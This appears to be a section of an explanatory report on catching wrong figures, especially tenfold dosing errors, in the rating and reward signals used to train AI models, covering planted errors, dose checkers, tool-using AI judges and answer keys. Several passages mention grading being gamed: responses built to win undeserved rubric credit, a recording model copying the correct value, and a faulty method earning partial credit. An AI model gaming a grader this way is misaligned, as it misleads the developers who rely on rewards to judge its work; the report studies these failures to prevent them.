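To measure a rater's detection rate, a developer has to know which figures are wrong. It can take answers that experts have verified, alter a figure in some of them, for example by changing 300 mg to 3,000 mg, and mix them into the rater's ordinary work. It also needs to include unaltered verified answers to measure false alarms.

Measuring individual raters this way is slow. If a rater catches about 63 per cent of errors, an estimate based on 20 planted errors is uncertain by about 21 percentage points either way, and one based on 100 is uncertain by about 9. If a rater judged 200 pairs a week and one in 20 had a planted error, it would take ten weeks to reach 100. Pooling results across raters gives a useful average much sooner.

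Planted errors could also keep raters alert. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of 10,000 figures were wrong, and only about one suspicion in twelve was justified. If the developer planted another 900 errors, and raters' detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, about half of their suspicions would be justified. Raters would have more reason to keep looking, provided they were told afterwards which suspicions were correct. But their suspicions about figures the developer hadn't altered would be no more reliable, and expecting errors might make them suspect more correct figures.

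If the rest of the answer still fits the right dose, raters will spot a planted error more easily than a natural one, and the measured detection rate will be too high. The developer must keep raters' mistaken choices on pairs with planted errors out of the training data.

### Experts and extra time

Raters who know a subject have a better idea of what its figures should be. In the mammogram experiment, wrong codes misled very experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones. But experts don't always check, and the primary care doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies missed most of the errors. A pharmacist filling in a form with a specific question about the dose would have both the knowledge and a reason to use it. Combining expertise with specific questions is therefore more promising than hiring experts to give overall preferences.

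Any of this would take more time than Hosking's crowd workers had, but extra time alone may not be enough. Raters given two more minutes and the same form might read the headings and advice more closely and still not multiply 20 by 15.

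## Trials of calculators, dose limits, search and AI checkers

If raters won't multiply 20 by 15, software can do it for them. To check the polished paracetamol answer, a program would need five steps:

1. Read the value and its unit, 3,000 mg, and note that it is a single dose.
2. Convert the value to the unit of the reference range, here milligrams.
3. Divide by the child's weight: 3,000 ÷ 20 = 150 mg per kg.
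4. Compare the result with the usual range, 10 to 15 mg per kg.
5. If it falls outside, calculate the log error from the nearer end of the range, log10(150 ÷ 15) = 1, and flag the answer if that exceeds a set limit.

For the same 20 kg child, the program would handle other answers like this:

| Stated dose | mg per kg | Log error from the range | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mg | 15 | 0 | Nothing |
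| 600 mg | 30 | 0.30 | Dose doubled |
| 30 mg | 1.5 | 0.82 | Decimal slipped |
| 3 g | 150 | 1.00 | Decimal slipped |
| 15 mg | 0.75 | 1.12 | Weight left out |

A limit of 1 would miss the 30 mg dose, which is a tenth of the correct 300 mg but only 0.82 from the bottom of the range. To catch every tenfold dosing error for this drug, the limit has to be about 0.8 or lower.

Some drugs have usual dose ranges too wide for a limit to catch every tenfold error. *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery* (Siebert, Ehrler and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual range for norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, as 0.01 to 1 microgram per kilogram per minute. If someone enters 0.5 instead of 0.05, the dose is ten times too high but still within that range.

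The program also uses whatever weight and range it is given. If somebody enters the child's weight as 200 kg, a dose of 3,000 mg works out at 15 mg per kg and passes. If they enter 44, the weight in pounds, a dose of 660 mg passes, which is more than twice what the child should have. An outdated range causes the same kind of failure for every child. A correct single dose passes even if the answer says to repeat it every hour, unless the program also checks the timing.

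### A dosing app and infusion pumps

No one appears to have tested a dose checker with people who rate AI answers, but hospitals have tested similar tools. In a randomised crossover trial in Geneva, Siebert and colleagues had 20 children's emergency nurses prepare two drug infusions during a simulated resuscitation, one with a tablet app and the other with a standard printed table of infusion rates. The app took the child's weight and the prescribed dose, then showed how much drug to draw up, how to dilute it and how to set the pump.

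The nurses made mistakes in 14 of 20 preparations (70 per cent) with the table and in none of 20 with the app. Five of the mistakes were overdoses of 2 to 53 times the prescribed amount. The 70 per cent slightly overstates how many doses were wrong, because in two of the 14 cases the nurse miscalculated but arrived at the right dose by chance. The trial was small, and no errors in 20 attempts is compatible with a true error rate as high as 17 per cent. The team that ran the trial had also developed the app.

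Even so, the difference is very large, and the nurses in both conditions had help. With the printed table, they still had to do some arithmetic under stress. The app did all the arithmetic for them, and they didn't have to notice that anything was wrong. A rating form could likewise calculate the dose from the child's weight and show it beside both answers, so the rater only has to see which answer matches.

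Infusion pumps with dose limits work differently, because they let a person enter a figure and then warn if it is too high. After studying their unit's error reports, Kuitunen and colleagues set limits for four drugs at 10 per cent above the highest usual dose. They then programmed the pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, with both correct and incorrect rates:

| What they entered | Attempts | Attempts that set off a warning |
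|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | 32 | 0% |
| Ten times the usual dose | 32 | 100% |
| Two or five times the usual dose | 64 | 59% |
| The rate meant for a different drug | 98 | 24% |

The dose limits caught every tenfold overdose with no false alarms, but they missed many smaller errors. For example, a 1 kg baby might need fentanyl at 0.1 mL an hour, but the limit for that baby was 0.44 mL an hour, so a nurse could quadruple the rate without a warning.

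The perfect score for tenfold errors depended on fairly narrow ranges. The Helsinki limit for norepinephrine was 0.55 micrograms per kilogram per minute, so a slip from 0.1 to 1 set off the alarm. Under the wider range Siebert and colleagues give, the same rule would put the limit at 1.1, and the pump would accept the error. The pumps had no lower limits in this test, so they could not have caught an infusion at a tenth of the right rate. The unit's staff had reported six decimal errors, and one was of this kind.

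### Warnings that people override

The pump test measured whether the software gave a warning, not whether a busy nurse would act on it. Kuitunen and colleagues used "soft" limits, which staff can override, because some babies in intensive care need more than the usual maximum. They note that badly chosen limits produce needless alerts, which staff get used to dismissing. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* that doctors override up to 95 per cent of the safety alerts from conventional prescribing software.

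People may ignore good warnings too. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in which a language model reviewed clinicians' notes and raised a red alert when it classed something as wrong or harmful. Experts later examined 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92 per cent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. The trial found no evidence that the system changed prescribing, although its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

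A dose checker on a rating form would have the same problem. If 1 per cent of figures are wrong, a checker that wrongly flags even 2 per cent of the correct ones will give more false warnings than true ones, and raters will start clicking past them. A developer could instead use a hard limit, so that a flagged answer can't win a comparison until a second person has looked up the figure. Raters could then no longer dismiss the warning out of habit, but every false alarm would take up the second person's time.

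### Pharmacists and language models

A language model can look for problems that a fixed dose limit doesn't cover, such as a dose that is normal for most people but too high for someone with failing kidneys. Ong and colleagues tested this in Singapore with six pharmacists and 40 written cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties. The cases contained 91 prescribing errors, and each patient typically had 13 medication orders. The pharmacists reviewed cases with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

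Pharmacists identified 61 per cent of the errors on average with the model's help, compared with 46 per cent on their own. The differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), although the paper presents the pharmacists' higher rate with the model as an improvement. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the pharmacists and model together identified 66 per cent and the model alone identified 52 per cent.

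Dosing was the only category in which the pharmacists did worse with the model, identifying 43 per cent of the errors compared with 52 per cent alone. With six pharmacists this may be chance, and the category also includes errors in how often or how long a patient takes a drug. But automation bias could produce such a drop if the pharmacists took the lack of a warning from the model to mean that a dose was fine. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model did poorly because dosing practice differs between countries and it had learned from general text instead of an up-to-date dosing guide. Giving the models extra reference material to search improved all the ones they tried except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

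Models have since improved, and in some comparisons they match professionals. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) introduced RxBench in *Human-Level and Beyond*. It is a set of more than 2,000 questions about reviewing prescriptions, covering 14 types of error, including wrong doses and ambiguous units. They tested 18 models on it and gave a 100-question version to 27 pharmacists from three hospitals. The best models matched or beat the pharmacists on some tasks. The paper cites a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 scored 5.23 for prescription review and pharmacists scored 9.90.

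RxBench's test conditions put the pharmacists at a disadvantage. They had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, and could not consult reference books, which the pharmacists in the Saudi clinic study relied on to check doses. The questions also came from training textbooks, which may have been in the models' training data. RxBench is therefore better evidence that a model could replace a hurried rater working from memory than that it could replace a pharmacist with a formulary.

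### AI judges that can search and run code

Automated judges can also use tools. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that reads two answers and decides whether to check facts on the web, run code or verify arithmetic. A language model then uses the results to pick the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary automated judge picks the better answer instead.

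To check facts, the system splits an answer into separate claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches for evidence. In the polished paracetamol answer, one claim would be that a 20 kg child can take 3,000 mg, so the dose would get its own check however good the headings were. But a language model still interprets the search results, and the system doesn't verify the pages it finds. A wrong page could therefore lead to a wrong result, as the old database entry would have for someone checking the $8 billion contract.

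The researchers tested the system on pairs in which one answer was known to be better. For the factual pairs, they had a model write two long answers to each question and then put errors into one of them. For the programming pairs, they set a correct solution against a failed attempt by GPT-4. The table shows how often different judges picked the right answer:

| Pairs | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
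|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short instructions | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5, short instructions | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 38% | 72% |

Three people without special expertise also judged the factual pairs. They called 18 per cent of the pairs a tie and picked the right answer in 77 per cent of the rest, slightly less often than the best judges with tools.

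The programming pairs resemble the paracetamol pair. Without tools, the judges did worse than guessing, possibly because they favoured the style of GPT-4's code even though it didn't work. When the code was run, they did better than guessing. A tool therefore helped most where the wrong answer was more attractive.

Detailed instructions alone helped nearly as much as the tools on the factual pairs. Under those instructions, the judge had to write its own answer before comparing the other two, much as a rater could be asked to work out the dose first. That step may not account for the whole gain, because the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, but it is cheap to try before paying for searches.

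The results for mathematics were mixed. On 116 school word problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, judges with tools picked the right answer only about 56 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o with detailed instructions and no tools did better. On a different set of maths problems, judges with tools did better than that same GPT-4o judge. Checking a multiplication with a calculator doesn't reveal that one of the starting figures is wrong, which may explain some of the failures. In 9 of 30 mistakes that the researchers examined by hand, the system had picked an unsuitable tool. The judges tested are old by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones may gain less from tools because they make fewer mistakes without them.

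### Critiques that point to a possible error

A model can assist the rater, rather than replace them, by writing a critique that shows where to look. In the best-known test, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who saw these critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone.

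If the hurried raters in the earlier calculation also improved their detection of magnitude errors by half, from 30 to 45 per cent, the correct answer would win 56 per cent of comparisons and the learned gap would change from −0.24 to +0.24. But the flaws in those summaries included important omissions as well as inaccuracies, so the 50 per cent gain may not apply to wrong figures. Recchia and colleagues also describe the tasks as relatively simple and argue that harder subjects need their own tests.

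Their paper also notes that a judge can reject a bad answer for a bad reason. Suppose a critique complains that the paracetamol answer is too long, and the rater rejects it for that reason. The label is correct, so a study that counted correct labels would record a success. But the rater still doesn't know about the overdose, and will choose wrongly when the next one appears in a short answer. To find out whether critiques help with figures, a study would have to ask raters what was wrong as well as which answer was better.

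### Turning the figure into a reward

When the correct figure is known, a developer can calculate the reward from it without raters. Requiring an exact match would reject a sensible dose of 310 mg when the stored answer is 300 mg. A tolerance band solves this by accepting nearby figures, such as 285 to 315 mg for a band of 5 per cent either way.

How wide a range of answers to accept depends on the subject. For the number of piano tuners in Chicago, an estimate within a factor of two is good. For a child whose correct dose is 300 mg, the same range would accept 600 mg, which is too much. A range narrow enough for doses would reject good estimates.

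A band still gives every wrong answer the same reward, whether it is off by a factor of two or a thousand, which can also slow training. In a common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer scores 0, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's account of his own training runs, reports that this happened in about 70 per cent of the steps of one run on competition mathematics.

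The obvious alternative is a reward that falls as the log error grows, such as 1 − (log error ÷ 3), with a minimum of 0. This ranks a tenfold error above a thousandfold one, but it can have an unwelcome effect. Suppose the model writes four answers to the paracetamol question:

| Answer | 5% band | Falls evenly with log error | Falls steeply at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 mg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
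| 3,000 mg | 0 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| 300,000 mg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group average | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

If the reward falls evenly as the error grows, the 3,000 mg answer scores exactly the group average, because the absurd answer lowers that average. Training then does nothing to discourage a tenfold overdose. A reward that drops steeply at first avoids this while still ranking the two errors. Its designer has to choose how steep the drop should be by judging how serious the errors are.

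Verma warns that partial credit carries a different risk, because a faulty method can earn it by giving an answer close to the right number. A model that ignored the child's weight and always answered 250 mg would score well on a test that mostly covered average-sized children.

### Reading the figure before judging it

A figure in a long answer has to be found before it can be checked. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing both with questions about images. For each criterion with a definite answer, a language model reads the response and records the value it states. A simple program then compares that value with the correct one. If the response fails an essential criterion, its whole reward is zero. Under this rule, a wrong dose in the paracetamol answer would cancel any credit for clear headings.

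The model that records the value is never shown the correct one. Yu and colleagues tested this precaution with responses designed to earn undeserved credit. When the model was shown the correct values, it wrongly gave credit on 7.5 per cent of the criteria for plausible but wrong responses, compared with 5.6 per cent when it wasn't. For responses that discussed the problem without giving a final answer, the rates were 15.7 and 11.5 per cent. The model may have copied the correct value instead of recording what was in the response. HSIB's primed checks carry the same risk.

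Accuracy on ordinary responses stayed at about 95 per cent whether or not the answer was hidden, so a developer who tested only those responses would have seen no reason to hide it.

The method can miss unit errors because the program compares only the numbers, and the unit appears only in the wording of the criterion. If the correct levothyroxine dose is 100 micrograms, the stored value is 100. An answer of 100 milligrams also contains the number 100, so it could pass unless the model converts the unit. Recording the unit with the value and converting both doses to a common unit, as in the dose check, would fix this.

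Programs that read answers without a language model can make the opposite error and reject correct figures. In September 2026, Atta-Duncan reported that a strict reading program had done this with all five models in the study. It could read "1.494e4" but not "1.494 × 10⁴", and the models' instructions hadn't mentioned the difference. On problems that contained scientific notation, the models scored from 0.5 to 35 per cent with the strict program, and from 89 to 99.6 per cent once it could read both forms. A developer who used the strict version as a reward would have penalized correct arithmetic and taught the models to avoid a standard notation.

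Better reading did not fix a second problem, which involved units. When quantities appeared in smaller units, such as centimetres instead of metres, Mistral Small 4 got 301 of 1,000 problems wrong. Of those errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. These came almost entirely from two kinds of problem. All of them had a valid number and a valid unit, so a format check alone would have accepted them. The other four models did much better.

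A checker that has the correct figure can divide the stated value by it. If the result is exactly 10, 100 or 1,000, the likely cause is a slipped decimal or a wrong unit, and a developer can count those errors separately from faulty reasoning.

A checker that doesn't have the correct figure has much less information to work with. Atta-Duncan tried giving a model the same problem in three notations and treating any disagreement between the answers as a warning. Across 1,200 trials this produced 122 warnings, 121 of them false. The models rarely failed on these problems, so there were few errors to find, but people would soon override warnings that are wrong 99 per cent of the time, as they do some other alerts.

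Some looser reading programs take the last number in the text as the answer. If a response says "give 300 mg, and no more than four doses in 24 hours", such a program records a dose of 24. Verma describes one that picked up intermediate numbers because the model had run out of space before reaching its conclusion, which made a good model look broken. He recommends asking for the final answer in a fixed place, not guessing when it isn't there, and comparing values instead of text, so that ½ matches 0.5.

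### Faulty answer keys

All of these rewards depend on the stored answer being correct. If it is wrong, the program will mark a correct answer as an error.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 1 per cent of the stored answers are wrong, and a model also gets 1 per cent of the questions wrong. In 10,000 questions, the program will reject about 200 answers, about half of which will be correct answers rejected because the key is wrong. If the model's error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, about nine in ten of the rejected answers will be correct. Training on those rejections would push the model towards the errors in the key.

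A magnitude error in a key is especially harmful because the program rewards the overdose and rejects the right dose every time, whereas human raters might disagree with each other. But it is one of the easier faults to find. Developers can list the questions on which a strong model repeatedly differs from the key by an exact power of ten, and have someone redo those sums. For doses, they can also run the five-step check on the key before training, which would flag a stored answer of 3,000 mg for a 20 kg child.
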